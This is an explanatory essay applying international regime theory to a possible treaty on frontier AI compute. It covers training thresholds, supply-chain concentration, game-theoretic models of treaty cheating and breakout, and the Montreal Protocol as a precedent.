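# International regimes for AI compute: membership, enforcement and the assumptions of regime theory

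## What an international compute regime would govern

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems, together with the chips and data centres that supply it. Some researchers have proposed that states place its largest uses under common rules, as they did with nuclear material. Political scientists call such an arrangement an international regime. Regime theory, a part of international relations, explains how states with no government above them set up shared rules, maintain them and secure compliance. How far the theory applies to compute depends on what compute is, who makes it and what states would gain by controlling it.

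### Measuring a training run

Developers train a model by running a program that processes a very large body of data and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is the use of copies of the trained model to answer questions and carry out tasks. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes thousands of AI chips (processors specialised for this work) wired together. Running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

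The regime would measure compute in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The total for a training run depends on the model's size, the amount of data, how often the developer reuses the data, and the training method. Engineers commonly estimate it as six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes: two to compute an output and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

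A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal obligations or prohibitions apply. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). An American executive order of 2023 set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, but a new administration revoked the order in January 2025. Proposals for international agreements vary more widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten 2026) compared eight proposals and found four that would prohibit training above a threshold. Those thresholds range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

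The European threshold applies to the total number of operations used to train a model. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) mistakenly describes it as a number of operations per second, which would make it a rule about machines. The American order had a separate test for machines, which covered clusters that had fast networking and were capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would take about 28 hours to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and twelve days to reach 10²⁶, though real training runs do not achieve a cluster's full rated speed.

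Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date, and it can become too low for one purpose and too high for another. According to Ansari, frontier training compute has doubled roughly every six months, so a threshold that once covered a handful of models soon covers many. One group of researchers he cites therefore wants the European threshold raised to 10²⁶ FLOP. Algorithms also improve, so a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP one year takes less the next. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a treaty's threshold would have to come down over time. Both can be right, because the European law tries to identify the leading models, while a treaty against catastrophe would have to cover any model with a dangerous capability.

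### Few makers, countable chips

AI systems depend on compute, data, algorithms and the skill of the people who build them. Rule-makers have concentrated on compute because the other inputs are hard to control. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, and the American government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. A chip is a physical object that its owner can unplug and an inspector can count, and its data sheet lists its performance. Chips are also conspicuous in large numbers, since 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick, draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that satellites can detect.

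The same chips can train a model, serve customers of an existing one or simulate the weather, so finding a data center does not reveal how its chips are used. Enforcing a rule about training requires some information about the computation itself.

The strongest reason for the interest in compute is that a few companies dominate its supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Chip manufacturers use these machines to produce the logic part of the chip, which does the calculating, and the Taiwanese company TSMC is by far the largest of these manufacturers. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC. Those figures cover chips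 of every kind. For the advanced production processes on which AI chips depend, *AI Chip Components*, a set of estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts TSMC's share of world capacity at the "vast majority".

A logic chip is of little use for AI without high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make nearly all of this memory. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives rounded market shares of 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron in the second quarter of 2026; a year earlier SK Hynix had 64%. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망*, reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein, based on Korean export statistics, that Samsung's sales may have passed those of SK Hynix in the third quarter. For a regime, the ranking matters less than the concentration of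 supply in three companies. TSMC controls essentially all the capacity for advanced packaging, the next step, which joins memory and logic on a thin layer of silicon.

Nvidia designs most of the chips this process produces. Sastry and colleagues put its share of data-centre graphics processors above 90%, but their figures date from 2021 to 2023 and leave out other types of chip. Google, which designs its own chips, holds around a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes about three quarters of Google's holding to those in-house chips, which makes them nearly a fifth of the world total. Nvidia's use of high-bandwidth memory is a more recent indication of its weight. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the world's use at over 75% at the end of 2025, up from roughly 45% at the start of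 2024.

Most of the finished chips go to a few owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. Even the best-resourced developers of frontier models, including OpenAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta, together probably used less than half of the world's supply. Many frontier developers rent compute from such owners, so a government could reach them through the companies they rent from. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) develops this idea, casting compute providers as record keepers, verifiers of what customers do, and enforcers.

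This picture of a chain with a few narrow points needs two qualifications. First, the count of chips is incomplete. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might remain unaccounted for even after further tracing. Second, the concentration may weaken. SMIC's revenue grew by 20% in a single quarter of 2026, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT's share of the market for ordinary memory rose from 4% to 10% in a year. Neither figure measures AI chips, but both show a second set of suppliers growing outside the reach of the countries that now control the narrow points.

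### A regime has four elements

In 1982, the American political scientist Stephen Krasner gave the standard definition of a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which actors' expectations converge in one area of international relations. In a compute regime, for example, states might agree on a rule that anyone planning a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP must declare it and admit inspectors.

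Krasner's *principles* are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct. Here they would include the beliefs that the largest training runs produce the systems with the greatest capacity for harm, that the harm could cross borders, and that the number of operations in a run is a reasonable proxy for that capacity. A government that worried mainly about small specialised models, some of which could be dangerous despite using little compute, would not share these principles and would see little point in the rule.

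*Norms* are general rights and duties. A state with a large run on its territory would owe the others notice and access. In return, their main duty would be to ensure that inspectors look only at what they need to check the state's declaration and do not take trade secrets home.

The *rules* turn these duties into specific instructions. They would set the threshold, the number of days of notice and the places inspectors may enter. They would also have to define a single training run, since a developer could stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages or across several sites.

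*Decision-making procedures* determine who may change the threshold, who may order an inspection at short notice, and whose vote establishes that a party has broken the rule. Because the right threshold changes every year, these procedures may matter more than the threshold itself. The European AI Act, for example, allows changes to its threshold but contains no formula for them.

Krasner also distinguished new rules and procedures, which are changes within a regime, from new principles or norms, which replace it with another regime or with none. The imagined compute regime would survive if the parties lowered the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. It would not survive if they kept the threshold but barred foreign inspectors, because that would end the norm of access, even though the declarations might continue for years.

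The definition is based on expectations, so a signed text is not enough. States would have to expect one another to declare their runs, and for that they would need a way to check. Ansari points out that the European, American and British approaches have all relied on compute figures from developers, and that none established an independent technical way to verify them.

### Chips, access and safety are different goods

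Economists classify goods by whether the supplier can exclude people and whether one person's use leaves less for others. People who discuss "sharing" or "controlling" compute often conflate three things that differ on these criteria.

Chips are private goods. An owner can exclude others from using them, and a chip running one developer's job cannot run another's at the same time, as Sastry and colleagues stress when comparing chips with data and algorithms. An agreement can ration, tax or withhold such goods.

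Access to compute can be a club good, meaning a benefit that members share and outsiders do not get. Members share standing permission to buy advanced chips, or to rent time on them, without a special licence. One country's permission takes nothing from another's when there are enough chips, but members compete again when supply runs short. In May 2026, Epoch AI described all three makers of high-bandwidth memory as effectively sold out, with the shortage likely to last through 2027. A promise of access is worth less in such a market unless it specifies quantities.

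Safety from a catastrophe caused by someone else's AI system is a collective good, because nobody can be excluded from it and one country's enjoyment of it does not reduce another's. If a model helped a criminal group design a new pathogen, the outbreak would also reach countries that had stayed out of an AI treaty. If the treaty's members prevented the outbreak, those countries would benefit too. This makes free riding possible, which means enjoying a collective good without contributing to it. A state may prefer that all other states restrain their developers while its own continue unrestrained.

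The difference between access and safety matters in negotiation because governments want different goods. Developing countries have mostly asked for access. Bernabei and colleagues, for example, quote a United Nations advisory body that wants "federated access" to compute. Proposals to prevent catastrophe focus on restraint. A regime could link the two by giving access to states that accept safety rules, but only because suppliers can withhold chips, which they can't do with safety itself.

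### The least careful capable actor

Collective goods also differ in how individual efforts combine. With greenhouse gases the efforts add up, so if most large emitters cut their emissions, the world gets most of the benefit. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described another type, which he called the weakest-link case. In his example, each citizen of an island builds the stretch of sea wall in front of their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the smallest contribution determines how well the whole island is protected.

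AI safety may depend mostly on the least careful developer. Suppose ten developers can train a dangerous system, and, using invented numbers, nine of them each run a 0.1% risk of catastrophe in a year while the tenth runs a 5% risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999⁹ × 0.95, or about 5.9%. Halving the risk from all nine careful developers lowers the total only to 5.4%, while halving the tenth developer's risk alone lowers it to 3.4%.

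The sea wall analogy is misleading in one respect, because the combined risk depends on the number of developers as well as on how careless they are. By the same arithmetic, a hundred developers at 0.1% each would produce a combined risk of 9.5%, even if none of them were reckless. The analogy fails altogether if a careful leader's systems can protect everyone, say by finding and fixing the software flaws that a careless developer's system would exploit. Safety would then depend on the best defender, and a coalition of a few could supply it. Which description fits probably depends on the danger, since defenders can patch software in days but have far less scope to defend against a pathogen.

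Where safety depends on the weakest link, which states join matters more than how many. Koopmanschap and Barten hold that any capacity sufficient to violate an agreement must be under control, wherever it is. A hundred member countries without large clusters would add little to safety today, while the absence of one country with many would remove most of the benefit. The regime also needs the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines, even if they train nothing dangerous themselves. Bernabei and colleagues argue that the United States gains little by cutting off the domestic supply of compute to criminal and terrorist groups if those groups can get it from another supplier. On present market shares, that makes the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea necessary partners alongside the United States and China.

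A regime could begin with a handful of states, but over time it would need more members or would have to keep chips from states that stayed out. Better algorithms and chips reduce the size of the facility needed for a violation, and smaller facilities are more numerous and harder to find. Satellite images reveal most AI data centres above 10 megawatts if nobody has tried to hide them, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above that size worldwide. The estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 for data centres above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about a hundred H100s. From outside, an AI facility that small looks like any other commercial site.

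As of early December 2026, no international regime limits frontier compute. Governments have adopted partial controls, including the European threshold and American limits on chip exports. Proposals for international agreements were still at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage" in April 2026, according to Ansari.

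## How regime theory explains cooperation, and what it assumes

Under a compute regime, governments would be expected to do things they would rather avoid, such as letting foreign inspectors into a data centre, and no higher authority could force them to. In *After Hegemony*, the political scientist Robert Keohane (1984) distinguished cooperation from harmony. Under harmony, each government pursues its own policy and the results happen to suit everyone without negotiation. Governments cooperate when they adjust their policies to one another's wishes, which they need to do only where their interests partly conflict. Disputes over chips and inspections therefore do not rule out a regime. Scholars have given three main explanations of how regimes emerge: a powerful state provides them, governments want them because bargaining is harder without them, or new knowledge changes what governments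 want.

### A powerful state pays, or a few do

Theorists of hegemonic stability hold that strong regimes need a hegemon, a state with far more resources than any other. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger drew the idea from the Depression of the 1930s, when, in his view, Britain was no longer able to stabilize the world economy and the United States was unwilling to do so.

The explanation treats a regime as a collective good. Suppose a regime costs 10 to run and is worth 30 to the world. If six equal states each receive 5 of that benefit, none will pay 10 for it alone, and each will hope that the others pay. If one state receives 12, it will pay the whole cost even if the others pay nothing. More generally, Keohane (1982) argues in *The Demand for International Regimes* that somebody has to organise a regime, and that a government will do so only if it expects to gain more than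 it puts in.

History only partly fits this account. American dominance weakened in the 1970s, but the trade and monetary organisations that the United States had sponsored after 1945 did not collapse. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, also found a gap in the theory's logic, which assumes that states cannot act collectively. Without that assumption, a hegemon's decline may even leave the group better off. In the example above, three of the six equal states could split the cost at 3.3 each and still come out ahead. Each would pay only if it believed that the other two would stop when it stopped. That is plausible for three governments that can watch one another but hard to imagine for sixty. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* applies the idea to the G7, the group of seven rich democracies, which it treats as a hegemon made up of several states.

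Critics have also doubted that the benefits are collective goods, because a country can open its market to some partners and close it to others. Gowa's *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* lists the collective-goods premise as one of three premises of the theory that critics attacked. Access to chips is excludable in the same way, so a state that dominates their supply could ask for contributions in return for access and would not have to support a regime alone.

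### Bargaining without rules is expensive

Keohane objected that hegemonic stability theory covers only the supply of regimes and leaves out why governments would want them. He began with the economist Ronald Coase's theorem that a factory and the neighbours whose air it pollutes can reach an efficient bargain without a regulator, provided that the law settles who is liable, everyone has full information and bargaining costs nothing. None of these conditions holds between governments, and Keohane argued that regimes are useful because they partly make up for their absence.

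Regimes can make bargaining easier. Governments could deal with large training runs one at a time, but for each run they would have to agree again on how to count the operations, who may inspect and how to protect trade secrets. Keohane considered a regime worth having if these separate deals would take more effort than setting up the regime and making the same deals inside it. He expected this where issues are numerous and closely linked, a condition he called issue density. Compute probably qualifies, because a decision about training runs also affects chip exports, energy and military planning.

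Keohane put more weight on information. He borrowed from George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer a low price for all of them and drive away the owners of good cars. Likewise, a government that cannot tell sincere promises from empty ones will discount them all and turn down some agreements that would have benefited both sides. Governments discount promises less when there is monitoring and a neutral staff gives all members the same figures. Keohane inferred that secretive governments make worse partners, because outsiders cannot judge how committed they are to their agreements. However, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have shown that openness in arms control also carries a risk, because what an inspector learns can help an attacker.

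Most regimes control behaviour, but Keohane pointed out that some insure against bad luck instead. Members of the International Energy Agency, for example, agreed in the 1970s to share oil in an emergency. Such pooling works when a misfortune affects only some members. It makes little sense against a disaster that would affect all of them at once, so a regime against AI catastrophe would have to control what its members do, which would limit their autonomy more than insurance would.

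A regime that governments join willingly can still be unfair. Keohane stresses that governments choose within limits that stronger ones may have set beforehand. During and just after the Second World War, the United States controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves and increased its control over Middle Eastern oil, which made it harder for Britain to resist American plans for trade and money. Some regimes, such as cartels, exist to impose costs on outsiders.

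### Experts change what governments want

Both explanations so far take a government's wishes as given. Ernst Haas, who also contributed to the 1982 debate, studied how governments learn, and Keohane saw his own analysis as complementing that work. Haas's son Peter developed the idea with the concept of an epistemic community, a network of specialists who share beliefs about causes and have a recognised claim to advise on policy. In 1989 he published a study of the plan Mediterranean countries had agreed on to reduce pollution of their sea. Marine scientists gained posts and influence inside several governments, and the countries where they had the best access to decision-makers became the plan's strongest supporters.

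The explanation matters for compute because the case for regulating it depends heavily on the factual belief that the largest training runs produce the most dangerous systems. If specialists in Washington and Beijing came to agree on that, their governments might discover a common interest that neither now recognises. The theory is much weaker as a forecast. It does not predict when experts will agree, and a government can listen to its experts and still decide that falling behind is worse than the danger they describe.

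### Why regimes outlast the conditions that created them

A regime is easier to maintain than to create. In an invented example, a regime costs 20 to set up and 3 a year to run, and yields 4 a year. Over ten years it would bring in 10 after running costs, which is less than the setup cost, so nobody would build it. If it already exists, nobody has a reason to leave, because the 20 has already been spent and staying brings in 1 a year.

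Habits of communication have the same effect. Keohane drew on Oliver Williamson's model of firms in a cartel, which has one stable state with much cooperation and another with little. Only a large change in circumstances moves the firms from either state to the other, so conditions too poor to start a cartel may be good enough to keep one going. Officials who have worked together for years know how their counterparts think and sometimes see one another's confidential papers, and they lose these advantages if the regime ends.

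Timing therefore matters for a compute regime. A severe crisis can prompt governments to found a regime they would not found in ordinary years, as the oil crisis did with the International Energy Agency, and the regime may survive after the alarm fades. Its rules may stop binding even if it survives. In August 1971 the United States broke with the Bretton Woods monetary rules, but the International Monetary Fund, the organisation at their centre, carried on. A compute regime could likewise keep its offices and annual meetings while its threshold became outdated.

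### The repeated game

Once a regime exists, each member has to decide whether to obey it. A prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which two parties would both do well by cooperating, but each would do better still by cheating. Suppose two governments promise to limit training runs. In each round, both score 3 if they both comply and 1 if they both cheat. If only one cheats, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. In a single round, each government scores more by cheating, whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so both cheat and score 1.

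Repetition can change the result. Suppose the game has no known end and each government values the next round at 0.9 times the present one. Each complies until it discovers that the other has cheated, after which both always cheat. Permanent compliance is worth 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.9² × 3 + … = 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 to each government.

Now let one government cheat in secret for *k* rounds while the other goes on complying. The cheat collects 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round afterwards, for a total of

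5 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ) ÷ 0.1 + 0.9ᵏ ÷ 0.1 = 50 − 40 × 0.9ᵏ.

Cheating does not pay if this is no more than 30, which means that 0.9ᵏ must be at least 0.5.

| Rounds the cheating stays hidden | 0.9ᵏ | Value of cheating | Value of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 14.0 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 20.8 | 30 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 28.7 | 30 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 30.9 | 30 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 38.7 | 30 |

The threat of punishment therefore deters cheating only if the cheating would stay hidden for six rounds or fewer, so inspectors do not have to catch a violation at once.

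The deadline depends on the payoffs. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses the same game to show that cooperation is more likely when states gain little by exploiting others and lose a lot when nobody cooperates. If each side's payoff from a race is 2 instead of 1, the longest concealment that punishment can deter falls from six rounds to three. With the payoff still at 1, it also falls to three if governments value each round at 0.8 times the one before. Governments could plausibly be this impatient about AI, since they may doubt that next year's restraint will be worth anything.

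Linking compute to other issues has the opposite effect. Keohane imagines a government whose manufacturers want import quotas on nuts and bolts. The government may refuse because breaking trade rules would hurt its chances of selling semiconductors abroad. If partners respond to cheating on compute by withdrawing other benefits too, so that the cheater gets 0 in each round after discovery, punishment deters cheating that stays hidden for up to eight rounds.

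Permanent punishment is the harshest response available within this simple game, so six rounds is an upper limit for these payoffs. Governments might not carry it out, because the punisher's payoff drops from 3 to 1 along with the cheat's, and both would gain by forgiving and starting again. A government that expects to be forgiven is less deterred from cheating.

### When one violation ends the game

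The calculation assumes that the injured government can still retaliate after it discovers the cheating. In trade it nearly always can. A country hit by a foreign tariff, for example, can impose its own a month later. Keohane observes that governments, unlike the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma, can usually reverse a decision to cooperate when a partner reneges, which reduces the incentive to cheat.

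A violation of a compute agreement might not be reversible in this way. Breakout is a secret or sudden violation by which a state tries to win a lasting advantage before others can respond. Suppose a hidden training run produced a system that let a state disable its rival's defences or stay permanently ahead in research. That state would get 5 in every later round and never drop to 1. Over ten rounds its total would be 50, against 30 for complying. Because it would get 5 rather than 3 in every round, violating would be better however much either side valued the future, so patience, which sustains cooperation in the ordinary repeated game, would no longer help.

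Breakout can be the better choice even when success is uncertain. If a failed attempt is discovered after one round, it is worth 14, so breakout is better once its chance of success exceeds 16 in 36, or about 44%. If victory is worth 200 instead of 50, the threshold falls to about 9%.

In this case, inspectors must discover a violation within the response window, the time in which others can still respond effectively. If a secret run needs four rounds to produce a decisive advantage, discovering it in the sixth is too late, although the table counts six rounds as safe. Nobody knows whether AI can confer such an advantage. Rivals may copy the system within months, in which case the ordinary repeated game is the better guide. A government's decision and its willingness to trust a rival will both depend on whether it believes such an advantage is possible.

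### Does high compliance show that rules work?

Compliance is behaviour that matches the rules, whether or not the rules caused it. International lawyers have long observed that states keep most of their obligations most of the time. In 1993 the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes attributed most violations to ambiguous treaty language, governments' lack of capacity to do what they promised, and the time that social and economic change takes. They argued that few violations are calculated cheating. They preferred clearer rules, technical help and persistent discussion to sanctions, which are costly and which governments rarely use.

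Under a compute treaty, developers and inspectors could disagree in good faith about whether two stages of training are one run. A country with one rented data centre and no officials who understand training records might fail to report properly for years.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom answered in 1996 that a good record of compliance may only show that the rules were shallow. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A treaty that capped training runs at ten times the size anyone had planned would have perfect compliance and no effect. Deeper rules require larger sacrifices, so states gain more by cheating and enforcement has to be stronger. In the repeated game, too, punishment deters cheating that can be concealed for up to ten rounds if the payoff from cheating a complier is 4, but only up to six rounds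 if the payoff is 5.

Both accounts can be true of different treaties, or of different members of one treaty. They conflict over what to do first when inspectors find a large cluster that a country did not declare. Chayes and Chayes would ask whether the rule was clear and give the country time to correct its declaration. If the country is cheating, the delay helps it. Members can ask first if they have several years to respond, but if they have only a few months, they may have to act on doubtful evidence, and they will sometimes punish a government that made an honest mistake. Statistics on past compliance cannot settle which response is better for compute, because they come mostly from treaties under which a violation could be put right later.

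### Power, and who gains more

Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, thought in 1982 that the study of regimes was a fad. She found the term imprecise, and she said those who used it favoured American-led institutions, treated politics as static and focused too much on states. Keohane's work answers some of these criticisms. He insists that regimes are not good in themselves and may harm outsiders, and he later narrowed the term to institutions with explicit rules that governments have agreed. Strange's objection about states has held up better, because a few companies own most of the world's AI compute and a theory in which only governments choose may miss the most important choices.

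Joseph Grieco, a realist (a member of the school that explains world politics by power and insecurity), raised another difficulty in 1988. Keohane assumes that governments want to do as well as they can. Grieco argued that they also worry about a partner doing better, because the partner may later become an enemy. He modelled this by subtracting from a state's payoff a fraction of the amount by which the other side's payoff exceeds it. Suppose an agreement gives country A 4 a round and country B 2, and B subtracts half the gap. B then values the agreement at 2 − 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1, no better than a race, and has no reason to sign even though it would gain in absolute terms. Cheating also becomes more attractive, because the cheat values the victim's loss as well as its own gain. If both governments weigh gaps at one half, the longest concealment that punishment can deter in the earlier game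 falls from six rounds to three.

Keohane replied that concern about relative gains is strong when there are only two main parties and one can turn its gains into military force against the other, and weak elsewhere. An institution can also help by dividing the gains more evenly. This is a reasonable defence of regimes for trade among allies, but it is much weaker for frontier compute, because the two most important parties are rivals and both expect AI to have military uses.

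John Mearsheimer, also a realist, went further in a 1994 article, arguing that institutions mirror the distribution of power and have almost no effect of their own, so powerful states follow the rules only as long as the rules suit them. Keohane and Lisa Martin answered the following year that governments put money and effort into institutions, which would be odd for the rational states of realist theory if institutions did nothing. They accepted that power shapes institutions but argued that institutions are still useful, since information is valuable to powerful states too. Their reply shows that governments expect to gain something from institutions, but not that a government would obey one when it thought its survival was at stake.

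Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, took a position between these two, arguing that regimes matter only under restrictive conditions, when states that act individually get results none of them wants. An unrestrained race to build dangerous AI systems might be such a case, but not if some government expects to win and likes that prospect.

### Security is harder than trade

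Robert Jervis asked in 1982 whether security regimes can exist. He thought them harder to establish than economic regimes, because security is more competitive, mistakes are more dangerous and a state can rarely tell how much security it has or needs. He found one clear example, the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers restrained themselves for some years after Napoleon's defeat because each expected the others to do the same. He did not count US-Soviet relations as a regime, since their rules of conduct followed directly from each side's power and interests.

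Jervis named four conditions for a security regime. The great powers must prefer a regulated world to one in which each fends for itself. Each must believe that the others value mutual security and restraint as it does. No major power can believe that expansion is the best way to be safe, and all of them must regard war and the pursuit of security alone as damaging to themselves.

Applied to compute, the last two conditions would require that no leading state believes the safest course is to get far ahead, and that all see an unrestrained race as expensive or dangerous in itself. The condition about beliefs is also demanding, because two governments might both prefer restraint and would still race if each thought the other was waiting for a chance to get ahead. Jervis had shown earlier that this fear eases when defence has the advantage over attack, and when others can tell a defensive posture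 from an offensive one. Chips make that distinction difficult, since the same cluster can train a model that repairs software flaws or one that exploits them.

### Politics inside states and between regimes

The repeated game treats each government as a single player. In 1988, Robert Putnam proposed a two-level game instead, in which leaders negotiate both with foreign governments and with the legislators, ministries and interest groups whose consent they need at home. He called the set of agreements that could win approval at home a country's win-set. A treaty is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap.

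Suppose one government could win domestic approval for any training threshold of at least 10²⁶ FLOP, and another for any threshold of at most 10²⁷. They could agree on any threshold in that range. If developers in the first country persuade its legislature to reject anything below 10²⁸, no threshold is acceptable to both countries, though neither leader has changed position. A leader who is weak at home can gain an advantage in negotiation by truthfully saying that the legislature will accept no further concessions. Domestic weakness also produces what Putnam called involuntary defection, in which a government signs in good faith and then cannot deliver what it promised. Partners who see only the broken promise may punish it as cheating.

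Regimes also overlap. In 2004 Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" for several regimes that cover parts of one subject with no hierarchy among them. Their case was plant genetic resources, which fall under separate agreements on farming, trade, patents and biodiversity. A government that dislikes the rules in one forum can turn to another, but a complex can also make progress in one part while another is stuck.

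*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) recommends narrow regimes for separate problems, with autonomous weapons as a promising place to start, because a limited subject may leave governments less to disagree about. But Keohane found that bargains across issues are easiest inside one regime, where the same officials handle both sides of the exchange. If trade ministries negotiate access to chips and security agencies negotiate inspections, each would have to give something up so that the other could gain. Narrow agreements may be quicker to reach, but exchanging chips for restraint probably requires one regime that covers both.

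### Assumptions for the cases to test

Applied to a treaty that limits frontier compute, the argument that regimes can sustain cooperation depends on six assumptions.

1. *States are the actors that count.* Governments must be able to direct the companies that own chips and train models. If a company can move its work abroad or refuse access, an agreement among governments covers only part of the problem.

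2. *Each state acts as one.* Whoever signs must be able to bind the legislature, the ministries and the armed forces, including those that run secret programmes.

3. *Interests are known and fairly stable.* The American reporting threshold of 2023 lasted only until the next administration revoked it. Partners who expect such reversals will offer less in return for a promise.

4. *States prefer mutual restraint to a race.* In the game, 3 must be worth more than 1 to both sides. A government that expects to win the race, or that counts a rival's gains as its own losses, may rank them the other way round.

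5. *Others see violations in time.* They must discover a violation while a response can still deprive the violator of its advantage, and this deadline may be shorter than the one in the repeated game.

6. *Punishment is possible, and someone will bear its cost.* A regime has no forces or markets of its own, so its members have to do the punishing. Every member would like another to pay for it, which makes enforcement itself a collective good and invites the same free riding as the restraint it protects.

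## The ozone treaty: making it costly to stay outside

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a treaty to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet light in the upper atmosphere. The ozone layer is a collective good, so any government could have tried free riding. But according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated the treaty and every member of the United Nations later ratified it. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) credits the treaty with halting 99% of the world's production of these chemicals.

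The most important ozone-depleting chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays and blow foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

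The treaty that followed was modest at first. It called for a freeze on CFCs at 1986 levels, a 20% cut by mid-1994 and another 30% by mid-1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. In 1990 governments replaced these targets with a complete phase-out. Rich countries finished by 1995, and the rest of the world had until 2010.

### Trade, time and money

Article 4 of the treaty restricts trade with non-parties. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* gives the original wording, which required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect. Members then had to list products containing the chemicals, and those that did not object to the list had to stop importing these products from non-parties too. They also agreed to consider banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them.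 Members had to discourage exports of the relevant technology to non-parties and give no new aid or credit for plants that would make the chemicals.

A country outside the treaty could therefore go on making CFCs, but it would lose most of its foreign customers. Factories had little reason to move there, because they could not sell back to members. The current text, also on the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's site, bans exports to non-parties as well. A non-party can keep trading if the members find at a meeting that it obeys the limits and has supplied data to prove it. A state that has not accepted the limits on a chemical added later counts as a non-party for that chemical.

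Poorer countries needed other reasons to join. Industrialised countries used more than 80% of all CFCs, and governments elsewhere saw no reason to pay for a problem they had not caused. India was planning to expand production and at first resisted joining, as Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* recounts. The treaty gave developing countries later deadlines, and in 1990 the rich countries agreed to set up a fund to help them pay for the change. The rich countries also promised access to technology but refused to make their companies license it.

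The economist Scott Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (2000) that such payments achieve almost nothing without enforcement. He thinks the fund replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut their own emissions with the problem of getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere.

### Why DuPont changed sides

The American company DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs, with nearly a quarter of world capacity in the mid-1970s. It opposed regulation for years. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, attribute its later support for the treaty mainly to its commercial interests, together with public alarm over the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation.

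By the 1980s CFCs were a poor business. American consumers had turned against CFC spray cans, regulators had then banned them, and the remaining factories had too much capacity. DuPont's chemists had identified possible substitutes in the late 1970s, but the company stopped funding the research because no customer would buy a more expensive chemical while CFCs were still for sale. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs. The substitutes would also be harder to make, so fewer companies could compete. Only governments could create a market for the substitutes, by restricting CFCs everywhere. Refrigerator buyers would hardly notice the increase, because the coolant was a small part of the price.

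In September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits. European producers suspected that it had made a breakthrough in substitutes, but they reluctantly accepted limits that left room for some growth. After the treaty, scarcity made even the old chemicals more profitable. In August 1988 the Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported an official US projection that the five American producers would gain about $7 billion.

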